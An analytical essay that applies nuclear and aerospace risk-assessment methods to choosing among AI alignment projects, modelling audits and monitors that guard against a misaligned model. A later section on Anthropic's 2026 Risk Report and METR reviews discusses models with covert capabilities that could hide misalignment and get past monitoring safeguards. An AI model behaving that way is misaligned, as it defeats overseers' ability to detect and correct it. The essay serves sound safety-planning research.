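| Procedure | 0.0035 | +0.0105 | 0.014 | 8% | 33% |

The monitor ranks first by individual effect but last by total effect, while the tool ranks just ahead of the procedure in both cases. Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A planner who can fund only one project needs the individual effects and should choose the monitor. A planner who has budgeted for all three and must cancel one needs the total effects, which measure the loss from dropping each project while keeping the other two. Cancelling the monitor loses the least, so the tool and the procedure are the best pair.

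Between these two extremes, neither column is reliable. A planner with ten projects and money for five would need to know the combined effect of each group of five, and adding up five entries from either column won't give that.

The total shares add up to 87.5 percent. The sum can differ from 100 percent because the part for a pair counts toward the totals of both projects and the part for all three counts three times. Here the negative parts make it lower. If the planner funded only the tool and the procedure, their total shares would be 90 and 80 percent, which add up to 170 percent, because most of the benefit requires both projects. Total shares therefore can't be used to divide credit or money. That requires a rule for splitting the shared parts, such as the Shapley value.

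Total effects are also closely linked to Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance. *Total Order Reliability in PSA* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2010) shows that an event's total share equals its FV if the change runs from a system in which nothing ever fails to the system as it is now. For other changes the two can rank events differently, because FV depends only on the present state of the system, while total shares also depend on how much each probability changes. In the paper's example, a system fails if at least two of its three components fail, and the components have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The most reliable component has the lowest FV, 39 percent, compared with 69 and 80 percent for the others. But if its failure probability rises by 0.1 while the others' rise by only 0.02 and 0.03, it has the highest total share, 73 percent, compared with 14 and 18 percent.

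### Finding the effects without every combination

Analysts can calculate all three effects without working out the full split. They need R as it is now, with every project done, with each project done alone, and with each project left out in turn. For n projects, that takes 2n + 2 runs of the model. Three projects take eight runs, the same as trying every combination, but 20 projects take 42 runs instead of about a million.

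The saving is possible because an analyst can find a project's total effect by starting with every project done and undoing that one. The individual effects come from the same one-at-a-time calculation, except that it starts with none done. Borgonovo and Rabitti (2023), in *Screening*, call this symmetry a mirroring effect, meaning that an item's total effect in one direction has the same size as its individual effect in the opposite direction.

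The shortcut loses some detail because an interaction effect is a net figure. A project may strongly complement one neighbor and strongly substitute for another, and the two effects can cancel. Borgonovo's *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) warns of this for models in which raising a probability can either raise or lower the output, and treats other models as safe. The three-safeguard example is one of those other models, yet cancellation is possible there too. If the monitor project lowered the monitor's failure probability to 0.111 instead of 0.25, the tool's individual and total effects would both be 0.007, so its interaction effect would be zero, although the tool would still complement the procedure and substitute for the monitor. An interaction effect near zero is therefore a reason to check the pairs before treating a project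 as independent of the others.

### The lunar-mission study

*A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2011) contains the fullest test of the method on a large model. The model was built for NASA's lunar program and followed a mission through eight phases, from launch to landing on Earth. A companion paper, *Determining Interactions in PSA models*, describes the mission as hypothetical. The model had two bad outcomes, loss of the crew and loss of the mission, and covered seven main systems, including propulsion, electric power and life support. Each system had a separate fault tree for each phase.

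The model contained about 150 fault trees and 800 basic events. It included dependencies between systems, such as thermal control relying on electric power, and common-cause failures of redundant parts. After the analysts discarded combinations with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, about 4,446 minimal cut sets and 393 basic events remained. Borgonovo and Smith then raised all the probabilities together, each by an amount in line with its uncertainty, and split the resulting increase in risk. The 788 model runs took a few seconds on a personal computer.

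An event's interactions counted as material if they made up at least 10 percent of its total effect. By that test, interactions were material for 342 of the 393 events, and the other 51 affected the risk mostly on their own.

| Basic event | Individual share of the risk increase | Total share of the risk increase |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.34% | 34.5% |
| 143 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 374 | 16.8% | 16.8% |

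Borgonovo and Smith identify the events only by number, for confidentiality. Event 374 had the largest individual effect, so a manager who varied one probability at a time would have ranked it first. Keeping that event from getting worse would have avoided 16.8 percent of the increase in risk. Keeping event 152 from getting worse would have avoided 34.5 percent, even though its individual effect was close to zero.

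They repeated the analysis with the 393 events grouped into 15 systems, treating each as a single item. With only 15 items, they could compute the full split, which took 32,768 runs and about an hour. The largest single part was the interaction between systems 2 and 3, and no interaction among three or more systems was significant. System 2 had a total share of about 41 percent and system 3 about 35 percent, although system 3 had little individual effect. System 12 came next with 17 percent, mostly from its individual effect. Interactions outweighed individual effects for seven systems, while five others acted mainly on their own.

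A smaller study, *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, supports the same conclusion for a large loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor. Its model has 45 inputs, 44 for basic events and one for the frequency of the accident that starts the sequence. Borgonovo raised all of them from the low end to the high end of their uncertainty ranges and found a correlation of −0.03 between the ranking by individual effects and the ranking by total effects, so the individual ranking would have told a planner almost nothing about the total ranking. For example, the failure of one pump's heating and ventilation ranked 26th by individual effect and third by total effect.

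### How large a change has to be

As changes get smaller, the part for a pair shrinks faster than the individual parts, and the part for three events shrinks faster still. Borgonovo illustrates this with an accident that needs three failures, whose probabilities are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3. If each probability rises by 0.001, the first failure has an individual share of 31 percent and a total share of 35 percent, so either can be used. If each rises by 0.1, its individual share is 6 percent and its total share is 84 percent.

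Borgonovo and Smith looked for the point in the lunar model at which interactions start to matter. They widened the range of every probability in steps and recalculated the effects each time. They set the width using an error factor, the ratio of a distribution's 95th percentile to its median. Interactions became material at an error factor of 1.01 and dominated the results above 1.7. They estimate that the average change in probability was about 0.004 at the point where interactions became material, and conclude that interactions can be ignored only for smaller changes.

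The figure of 0.004 may be too high. Borgonovo and Smith convert error factors into changes in probability with the formula 2 × error factor × median, which doesn't approach zero as the range narrows. For the lognormal distributions they used, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles is

median × (error factor − 1/error factor)

At an error factor of 1.01, this is about a hundredth of what the printed formula gives. If the threshold was calculated with that formula, the correct value would be about 0.00004. Interactions became material once probabilities moved by about 2 percent of their own value, and this proportional result doesn't depend on the conversion.

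Each model has its own threshold. If all three failure probabilities in the three-safeguard example fell by the same amount, the procedure would pass the 10 percent test first, at a reduction of about 0.014, while the monitor would pass it only at about 0.18. The projects in the example lower the probabilities by between 0.25 and 0.7, which is more than either figure.

### From spacecraft to research plans

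Some of this applies to alignment research. A project worth funding is usually meant to change a failure probability a great deal, so a planner should expect interactions to matter until a calculation shows otherwise. The calculation takes little work, and Borgonovo and Smith apply it to a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some probabilities depend on others, as well as to fault trees. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists Bayesian networks alongside fault trees and event trees in its glossary of methods.

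The lunar result is easy to misapply to research, which is supposed to reduce risk, because Borgonovo and Smith studied increases in risk. Because of the mirroring effect, individual and total effects trade places when a change is reversed. If the spacecraft started in the worse condition and engineers restored every probability to its original value, event 152 would have an individual share of 34.5 percent and a total share of 0.34 percent. An engineer who tried one repair at a time would find it immediately. The study therefore shows that one-at-a-time analysis can miss the deterioration most worth preventing, but not that it misses the best improvement.

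The difference comes from how the failures combine. When a loss requires several failures together, one component getting worse does little harm while the others work, and repairing any one of them is enough to prevent the combination. Borgonovo and Smith observe that fixing either system 2 or system 3 would make their interaction disappear, so the two repairs are substitutes. The tool and the procedure, however, are complements, so trying them one at a time understates the value of the work. A planner can't learn from the lunar study which of these patterns is more common in alignment research.

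NASA's analysts also knew roughly how their systems fitted together, which matters because a split is exact only for the model used to calculate it. If the audit's OR gate were really an AND gate, the tool's individual share would be 79 percent instead of 17, and its total share would be 5 percent instead of 37.5. Barrett and Baum recorded this kind of doubt about gates in their diagram. Changing this one gate affects the tool's shares more than most plausible errors in the probabilities would.

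Total effects also assume that every other planned change happens, which suits equipment better than research because research projects often fail. Suppose the tool and monitor projects would both succeed if pursued. The tool project then reduces risk by a further 0.01575 if the procedure project also succeeds, but by only 0.0035 if it fails. The monitor project reduces risk by a further 0.007 if the procedure project succeeds and 0.021 if it fails. Dropping the tool project therefore loses more expected risk reduction than dropping the monitor project only if the procedure project has a better than two-in-three chance of success.

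## Measuring the importance of a group of events

A research direction usually corresponds to several basic events. For example, work on interpretability might improve the tool that auditors use, the procedure for reading its output and the monitor for the released model. The importance of the direction is therefore the importance of these events as a group.

Nuclear analysts have the same problem with equipment, because one component can fail in several ways. *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) reports that in 1998 Cheok, Parry and Sherry advised treating all the basic events for a component's affected failure modes as one group. Borgonovo and Smith quote their finding that there is "no simple relationship" between the importance of single components and that of a group. An analyst therefore can't score the events separately and then combine the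 scores.

### Group FV and group RAW

The group versions of Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) move every member of the group to the same extreme at once:

group FV = (R − R with every member at 0) / R

group RAW = (R with every member at 1) / R

In the three-safeguard example, the tool has an FV of 0.18, the procedure has an FV of 0.08, and the two together have an FV of 1. The audit still fails 80 percent of the time if only the tool is perfect and 90 percent of the time if only the procedure is. If both are perfect, it never fails, so R is zero. Most of the group's FV therefore comes from perfecting both together, and the individual scores leave this out.

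The group's RAW is 1.02, the same as for each part, because once the tool has failed, losing the procedure as well makes no difference. The values would also be equal if the audit worked well. After the tool and procedure projects, losing the tool, the procedure or both would multiply the risk by 3.6. RAW can therefore show that an audit has become worth protecting, but not that its two parts need each other.

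Borgonovo gives general rules for both measures. The RAW of a group of events under the same OR gate equals the RAW of each event in it, and the same holds for FV under an AND gate. Another rule, that the FVs of events under an OR gate add up to the group's FV, works only when failures are rare. For the tool and the procedure, the sum is 0.27, but their FV as a group is 1. Adding the cut-set versions of FV would give 1.73, and a share of the risk can't exceed 1.

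| Group | Sum of single FVs | Group FV | Group RAW | Risk cut by the two projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and procedure | 0.27 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.035 |
| Tool and monitor | 1.18 | 1 | 2.04 | 0.028 |
| Procedure and monitor | 1.08 | 1 | 2.04 | 0.02625 |

All three pairs have a group FV of 1, because any group that contains a complete path set does. Group FV is therefore a good check on whether a group of improvements could ever eliminate the risk, but it can't rank the groups that could, and group RAW ranks the best pair last.

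### A measure that adds up

According to Borgonovo, Birnbaum importance has no direct group version because it is a slope with respect to one probability at a time. Applying it to a group anyway can give impossible results. For example, under the rare-event approximation, a component with three failure modes fails with probability x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so setting the first two to 1 gives a "probability" of more than 2.

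One way around this is to add up the small changes in R that each member causes. Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994), in *Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees*, used a group's contribution to the gradient, the list of all the slopes, to compare groups of events in a risk model of the K Production Reactor. The differential importance measure, which Borgonovo and Apostolakis introduced in 2001, turns such contributions into shares:

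share for event i = (slope for i × change in xᵢ) / (sum of the same product over all events)

The shares of all the events add up to 100 percent, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. Suppose each of the three projects went only a hundredth of the way to its target. The tool would then account for 20 percent of the reduction in risk, the procedure for 10 percent and the monitor for 70 percent. The audit's share would be the tool's plus the procedure's, or 30 percent.

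These figures are accurate for changes that small, but not for the full projects. The two audit projects together, without the monitor project, cut R by 0.035, while the monitor project alone cuts it by 0.0245. The measure is additive only because it ignores interactions, and 70 percent of the two audit projects' reduction in R comes from their interaction.

The differential measure is still useful because it exposes the assumptions behind ordinary rankings. Borgonovo shows that ranking events by Birnbaum importance amounts to assuming that every probability changes by the same small amount, while ranking them by FV amounts to assuming the same small proportional change. Research projects are unlikely to fit either pattern. In the example, the monitor project halves the monitor's failure probability, and the procedure project cuts the procedure's by seven eighths.

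### Total effects of a group

For large changes, Borgonovo and Smith extend total effects to groups. A group's total share includes every part of the change in risk that involves at least one member and counts each part once. To find it, an analyst changes everything except the group and compares the result with the full change.

Their example is again the system that fails if at least two of its three components fail. When the failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 each rise by 10 percent, the risk rises from 0.0980 to 0.1171. If the second and third components had stayed as they were, the risk would have risen only to 0.1018, so as a group these two have a total share of 80.1 percent of the increase. Their separate total shares are 38.4 and 44.2 percent. These add up to 82.6 percent, more than the group's share, because both include the interaction between the two components.

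The double counting is much larger in the three-safeguard example. If a planner has budgeted for all three projects, the tool and the procedure have total shares of 37.5 and 33 percent, but the pair has a total share of only 42 percent. Cancelling either of the two loses most of what they achieve together, so cancelling the other too loses little more.

| Item | Individual share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
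| Audit (tool and procedure) | 83% | 42% |
| Monitor | 58% | 17% |

Grouping the two audit projects also removes the conflict between the rankings. When the three projects were ranked separately, the monitor came first by individual effect and last by total effect. The audit as a whole ranks above the monitor by both measures, although a planner would still have to compare the cost of two projects with the cost of one.

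### Accept-or-reject decisions

Borgonovo and Cillo consider a regulator who accepts a design only if its risk is below a threshold. They define an event's decision worth as the expected benefit of finding out, before the decision, whether the event will happen. It is zero if the regulator would make the same choice either way. Joint decision worth is the expected benefit of finding out about a group of events.

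Suppose the company in the three-safeguard example will release its model only if R is below 0.02. R is now 0.049, so the company holds the model back. Learning that the tool works would lower R to 0.04, and learning that the procedure is sound would lower it to 0.045. Neither finding would change the decision, so the tool and the procedure each have a decision worth of zero. Learning that both work would lower R to zero, and the company would release the model. The chance of learning this is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the benefit is the gap between the threshold and the new risk, which is also 0.02. The joint decision worth is the product of the two, 0.0004.

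The pattern reverses after the two audit projects. R is then 0.014 and the company releases the model, but learning that either part had failed would raise R to 0.05 and lead the company to stop the release. The tool's decision worth is 0.006 and the procedure's is 0.003. Their joint decision worth is 0.0084, slightly less than the sum, because a company that knows the tool has failed gains nothing by learning about the procedure. Borgonovo and Cillo describe decision worth as conditionally additive, meaning that the value for a pair is the value of learning about one event plus whatever the other adds once the first is known (here, 0.006 + 0.0024). Evidence about the two parts can therefore be complementary when audits are poor and partly redundant when they are good.

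Borgonovo and Cillo calculated the decision worth of single events for a loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, using a model with 48 basic events. When they set the threshold below the reactor's estimated risk, only the failure of the third pump had a decision worth above zero, though other events were also significant by FV and RAW. The design would have met the threshold only if that pump had become perfectly reliable. If every event had a decision worth of zero, no single repair could make a design acceptable, but a group of repairs still might, as with the tool and the procedure.

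Decision worth is meant for yes-or-no choices with a threshold. Borgonovo and Cillo recommend ordinary risk-reduction measures for finding the improvement that would most reduce an existing plant's risk.

### Where to draw the boundaries

All of these results depend on how the analyst groups the events. Borgonovo and Smith use groups that do not overlap, but research directions often do. For example, an interpretability program might carry out the tool and monitor projects, and an auditing program the tool and procedure projects. Alone, the first would cut R by 0.028 and the second by 0.035. These add up to 0.063, more than the existing risk of 0.049, because both figures include the same improvement to the tool. Together, the programs would cut R by 0.042.

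The simplest remedy is to treat the shared project as a separate item. If the two programs would improve the tool in different ways, the analyst has to estimate how good the tool would be after both. Adding their separate improvements could overstate the total, because the second team may mostly rediscover what the first found.

Single-event scores also depend on how finely the analyst divides the events, so a safeguard can fall in the ranking just because somebody modelled it in more detail. Suppose a monitor fails if it misses the bad behavior or if nobody responds to its alert, and these two events are independent, each with a probability of 0.293. The monitor still fails half the time and R stays at 0.049, but each new event has an FV of only 0.41, while the single event "monitor fails" had an FV of 1. Similarly, an analyst who never separated the tool from the procedure would give the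 single event "audit fails" an FV of 1.

The group FV of the monitor's two failures is still 1, so comparing whole safeguards avoids the problem. The differential measure also avoids it. Borgonovo proves that a component's share equals the sum of the shares of its basic events, as long as the assumed changes in those events match the assumed change in the component. However, coarse groups can hide how their parts depend on each other. A single score for the audit would not show that a better tool is worth little without a sound procedure, which matters if the planner can afford only one of them.

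Modeling the removal of a whole component requires more than setting its events to 1. Borgonovo cites Smith's advice to also estimate whether operators could recover the component, and to adjust the probabilities of common-cause failures and of the events that start accidents. For example, if a company lost its interpretability tool, its auditors might switch to another method, while a monitor that used the same tool might get worse.

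### Ranked lists and path sets

Even a good ranking can produce a selection that doesn't work. The three-safeguard example has three minimal path sets, meaning path sets from which no event can be left out: the misaligned model, the monitor failure, and the tool and procedure failures together. The two highest-ranked safeguards, the monitor and the tool, complete the second path set and half of the third.

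Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, objects to using importance measures to build a safety case, the argument that a facility is safe enough to operate. Youngblood argues that whether a selection of elements is adequate depends on the whole set, because the effect of including one element depends on which others are included. Treating the top of a ranked list as a safety case therefore misuses the ranking. Youngblood instead proposes a simple test, which is whether the safety case consists of complete success paths.

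Dropping items from the bottom of the list is just as risky. Importance measures are calculated with every component in the model in place, so a low score may depend on other components that the planner is also about to drop. In the example, the procedure scores lowest of the three safeguards, but if a planner dropped it and it always failed, the tool's Birnbaum importance would fall from 0.01 to zero.

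Youngblood does accept rankings for dividing resources within a set that analysts have already chosen by other means. The analysts can recalculate the importances with credit only for the set's members. The credit for each component also has to match the resources it gets. For instance, a company couldn't assume that an audit procedure is 90 percent reliable without paying for the work needed to make it that reliable.

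*Risk significance and safety significance* (Youngblood, 2001) proposed prevention worth, a measure for single elements based on path sets. An element has a high FV if the cut sets that contain it contribute a lot to the top event, and a high prevention worth if the path sets that contain it contribute a lot to preventing it. The two measures differ greatly for an immature safeguard. The tool's importance is 0.92 by the cut-set version of FV, but its path set is intact only when the tool and the procedure both work, which is 2 percent of the time. After the two audit projects, it would be intact 72 percent of the time.

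### Top event prevention analysis

Youngblood's alternative to ranking is top event prevention analysis, which builds the selection directly from the minimal cut sets. The analyst chooses a level of protection. At Level 1, the selection must include at least one event from every minimal cut set, at Level 2 at least two, and so on. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. List the minimal cut sets.
2. For each one, write down every way of preventing the required number of its events.
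3. Combine these options across all the cut sets and remove any combination that contains a smaller one. The combinations left are the prevention sets.
4. Choose a prevention set that is practical and affordable.
5. Run the original model with credit only for the chosen protections, to check that the risk is acceptable.

At Level 1, the prevention sets of the three-safeguard example are the three minimal path sets. At Level 2 they are

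- misaligned model and monitor failure
- misaligned model, tool failure and procedure failure
- monitor failure, tool failure and procedure failure

Each option combines two of the path sets, so it still prevents the harm if the protection in one of them fails. None of the three projects makes misalignment less likely, so only the last option remains. A company that wanted two layers of protection from these projects would have to fund all three.

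A realistic model might have 100,000 cut sets with three options each, and combining them all at once would produce about 3¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ terms. Analysts therefore add one cut set at a time and simplify after each step.

Youngblood and colleagues applied the method this way at Idaho National Laboratory in 2024, to a risk model of a nuclear plant called the Grizzly Gulch Generating Station. The work was part of a project on how to decide which equipment to protect against cyberattacks. They required Level 2 protection against core damage and Level 3 against a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

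The analysts began with a prevention set for core damage and added to it using importance measures. They then took that set as given and searched for the extra protections needed for Level 3. The model of large early releases had nearly 150,000 cut sets and potentially hundreds of millions of prevention sets, too many to find all of them. Twice, the analysts had to discard the larger sets and continue with the smaller ones, so their final choice met the criterion but may not have been the best available.

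Some cut sets couldn't reach Level 3 because they contained too few failures that the plant could guard against. One consisted of a ruptured steam generator tube, a bookkeeping label and only two such failures. The software marks these cut sets with a placeholder for the missing protection. The results contained 27 of these cut sets, each one event short. Youngblood and colleagues say these cases should be inspected, because two very strong protections may be enough.

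Research planners would also benefit from taking earlier commitments as given. A company already committed to the monitor project needs one more protected event in each cut set to reach Level 2. Preventing misalignment would meet this requirement, and so would the tool and procedure projects together, but the tool project alone would not.

The method suits alignment because it needs few probabilities. Youngblood and colleagues use it for cyberattacks partly because they doubt that anyone can credibly estimate how likely an attack is, and estimates for a misaligned model that works against its overseers are at least as uncertain. But counting layers ignores how strong they are. A monitor that catches half of the dangerous behavior counts the same as one that catches nearly all of it. Youngblood and colleagues say they still have no better measure of margin against cyberattack. Two layers that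 a single cause could disable also count as two, unless the analyst includes that cause in the cut sets.

### Path sets in Anthropic's risk report

The same analysis can be applied to AI companies' published safety arguments. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 15, 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the argument's eight claims fit together. Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on particular inputs. The risk from each is the product of three factors: roughly, the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and the chance that nothing stops it.

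The product for each kind of misalignment corresponds to an AND gate, and an OR gate combines the three kinds. The argument therefore holds only if each kind has at least one low factor.

| Kind of misalignment | Claim that it is unlikely or would do little harm | Claim that safeguards would probably stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Claim 2 | Claim 5 |
| Unknown, pervasive | Claim 3 | Claim 6 |
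| Unknown, context-dependent | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |

Claims 7 and 8 cover routes to harm that the other claims leave out and misalignment that somebody creates deliberately, so the argument always needs both. Among the rest, Claims 2, 3 and 4 form one path set and Claims 5 and 6 form another, which looks like two layers of protection.

Both path sets, however, depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. The LessWrong post calls this the most important claim, because much of the evidence that misalignment is rare or mild is that nothing worse has been seen, which is reassuring only if models can't hide worse misalignment. A model that could hide it might also get past the safeguards in Claims 5 and 6, so the failure of Claim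 1 would be a common cause that could break both path sets. Claim 6 is also weak by itself, since Anthropic says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view of where the argument's strength lies in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

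Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability is an unusual safeguard because AI companies are working to remove it, and it may already be weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the same models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns the automation of AI research, not the ability to evade oversight, so crossing it would be only indirect evidence about Claim 1.

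A planner who expects Claim 1 to fail should look for research that would complete another path set. Part of Claim 5 shows how much that can require. For harm that is still reversible, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of them would be visible to a monitor, and that the company would detect at least one and then prevent the harm. All four steps have to hold, so improvements to them are complements, like those to the tool and the procedure. Better detection would achieve little if most of the model's work was outside the monitor's coverage, or if nobody acted on the alerts in time.

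## Dividing credit among directions that work together

If a planner funds only the tool and procedure projects, their total effects add up to 170 percent of the combined cut in risk, so the teams can't both take full credit for their total effects. If each team claimed only what its project would have achieved alone, the claims would add up to 30 percent, leaving 70 percent of the reduction credited to neither team.

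### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together, has a standard rule for dividing credit, proposed by Shapley (1953) in *A Value for n-Person Games*. To apply it to research, we treat the projects as players that arrive one at a time. A project's marginal contribution is the risk reduction it adds when it arrives, which depends on the projects already there. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over every possible order of arrival.

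Three projects can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Tool | Procedure | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, procedure, monitor | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Tool, monitor, procedure | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Procedure, tool, monitor | 0.0315 | 0.0035 | 0.007 |
| Procedure, monitor, tool | 0.01575 | 0.0035 | 0.02275 |
| Monitor, tool, procedure | 0.0035 | 0.014 | 0.0245 |
| Monitor, procedure, tool | 0.01575 | 0.00175 | 0.0245 |
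| Average (Shapley value) | 0.0134 | 0.0108 | 0.0178 |
| Share of the 0.042 cut | 32% | 26% | 42% |

Every row adds up to 0.042, so the averages do too. In general, if C is the cut in risk from a set of projects,

Shapley value of i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [C(S and i) − C(S)]

The sum is over every set S of projects that excludes project i, and s is the number of projects in S. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the projects in S come before i.

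It is quicker to take the exact split of the combined reduction and divide each part equally among the projects involved. The tool's share is then 0.007 + 0.0245/2 − 0.0035/2 − 0.01225/3 = 0.0134.

The case for this particular average rests on four axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to what all the players achieve together.
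- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two.

No other rule satisfies all four conditions. Additivity is the least obvious of them, but it makes sense for a planner who adds the expected deaths from two separate hazards and wants the credit to add up in the same way. The rule is already used in risk analysis outside engineering. *RiskRank* (Mezei and Sarlin, 2016) describes how Tarashev and colleagues used it to divide the risk of a whole financial system among its institutions.

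### Credit and choice

The monitor and the tool get the most credit, 74 percent between them, but together would deliver only 67 percent of the full reduction. The tool and the procedure get 58 percent of the credit but would deliver 83 percent of the reduction. A planner who could fund only two projects and chose those with the highest Shapley values would therefore miss the best pair, as would a planner who followed the importance measures.

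The arithmetic is correct, but the Shapley values divide what all three projects achieve together, and a planner who can fund only two won't get that total. They also average each project's contribution over every set of projects that might already be under way, while the planner faces only one such set.

Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that decision makers who can specify their problem fully should solve it directly and use attribution only to explain results to other people. Weitze also disputes that the Shapley value is the only principled way to divide credit. Each cause must get credit for the effect it produces alone, Weitze argues, but any split of the joint effects is defensible, so analysts should report the whole range. If the planner funds only the tool and the procedure, the tool's share could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent and the procedure's from 10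 to 80 percent. The Shapley values are the midpoints, 55 and 45 percent.

The range of possible shares widens if one project leads to the other. Suppose the auditors improve their procedure only because the new tool exists. The tool's share could then be as high as 100 percent. Its Shapley value is 55 percent if we keep the improved procedure when we remove the tool, and 60 percent if we remove the procedure project along with it.

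The choice of rule can change a study's main result. Weitze reanalyzed an experiment in which people read a news story that focused on either Latino or European immigrants. The story's framing and the readers' anxiety together raised negative sentiment toward immigrants by 0.45 standard deviations. The part credited to framing ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 standard deviations, a fourfold difference, depending on which rule the researcher chose.

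### The Shapley interaction index

A project's Shapley value doesn't reveal whether the project earned its credit alone or in combination. The Shapley interaction index measures the combinations. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, derived it for groups of any size from axioms much like those above. For a pair of projects it is

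index for i and j = Σ [s!(n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [C(S, i, j) − C(S, i) − C(S, j) + C(S)]

where S now leaves out both projects. The second bracket is what the pair adds beyond the two separate contributions, given that the projects in S are already in place.

For the tool and the procedure, S is either empty or contains the monitor project. The extra reduction is 0.0245 in the first case and half that, 0.01225, in the second. Each case has a weight of one half, so the index is 0.018375. The index is −0.009625 for the tool and the monitor, and −0.007875 for the procedure and the monitor.

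According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), a positive index roughly means that a pair behaves like a minimum, and a negative index that it behaves like a maximum. An audit behaves like a minimum because it is about as good as the worse of its two parts. The index also equals the change in one project's Shapley value when the other project goes from impossible to certain. The tool's Shapley value is 0.00525 if the procedure project can't happen and 0.023625 if it is sure to happen, and the difference is again 0.018375.

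Joint importance describes a pair in the system as it stands, while the index averages over which other projects go ahead. Averaging helps a planner who doesn't know what others will fund, but positive and negative interactions can cancel out. In the earlier example of a company that needs two of three tests to flag a model, the first two tests are complements if the third is weak and substitutes if it is strong, so their average interaction could be close to zero.

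### The Barlow-Proschan index

Reliability engineers have their own version of the Shapley value. In 1975 Barlow and Proschan defined a component's importance as the probability that its failure causes the system to fail. *On the Extensions of Barlow-Proschan Importance Index and System Signature to Dependent Lifetimes* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) explains how this index relates to the Shapley value. Components fail one after another, and in any given order exactly one failure takes the system from working to failed. If the components' lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution, every order is equally likely, so the index is the Shapley value of the system's structure.

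Suppose a company keeps auditing a misaligned model with a tool and a procedure, and also runs a monitor. All three work at first but later fail. The model can do harm once the monitor and at least one part of the audit have failed. Of the six orders in which the three can fail, the monitor's failure is the one that makes harm possible in the four where it isn't first. The tool's failure does so in one order and the procedure's in one. The index is therefore 2/3 for the monitor and 1/6 for each of the others.

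The Barlow-Proschan index gives the monitor 67 percent, compared with 42 percent in the division of project credit, because it treats each part as going from fully working to fully failed. It doesn't account for how well each safeguard works today or how much each project would improve it.

Marichal and Mathonet extend the index to components with different or dependent lifetimes by weighting each order of failure by its probability. The values still add up to 1. If all three parts had constant failure rates and the monitor's rate was twice that of each other part, the monitor would fail first half the time, and its index would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. A less reliable monitor would get less of the blame, which makes sense for explaining breakdowns but would mislead anyone deciding what to repair.

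### The case against counterfactual impact

Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available, judge an action by its counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with the action minus the value of the world without it. In the forum post *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, Nuño Sempere (2019) argued that people who work toward shared results should maximize their Shapley value instead.

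In Sempere's first example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Two others cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors give to the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both of them. If each funds a small project instead, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, but the total is 20 instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it is higher for the better outcome.

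This is weaker evidence than it looks. Alice gains by joining the large project only if Bob joins too. If Bob funds one of the small projects, Alice has more counterfactual impact by funding the other. Two donors who reason this way can get stuck at the worse outcome, but they can also reach the better one.

Sempere's other cases, which concern blame and reporting, are stronger. In one, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, since the other nine would have done the same harm, while the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the blame. In another, four organizations must each spend $5,000 to save one life. Each can advertise that it saved a life for $5,000, although saving another would cost $20,000 in total.

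### Who counts as a player

Shapley values depend on how the analyst divides the world into players, as Sempere's post acknowledges. In one hypothetical case, a state government spends $60 million vaccinating people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that get another 500,000 people vaccinated. If the government counts as one player, the charity is credited with half of the extra vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity is credited with one eleventh, at $2.20 each.

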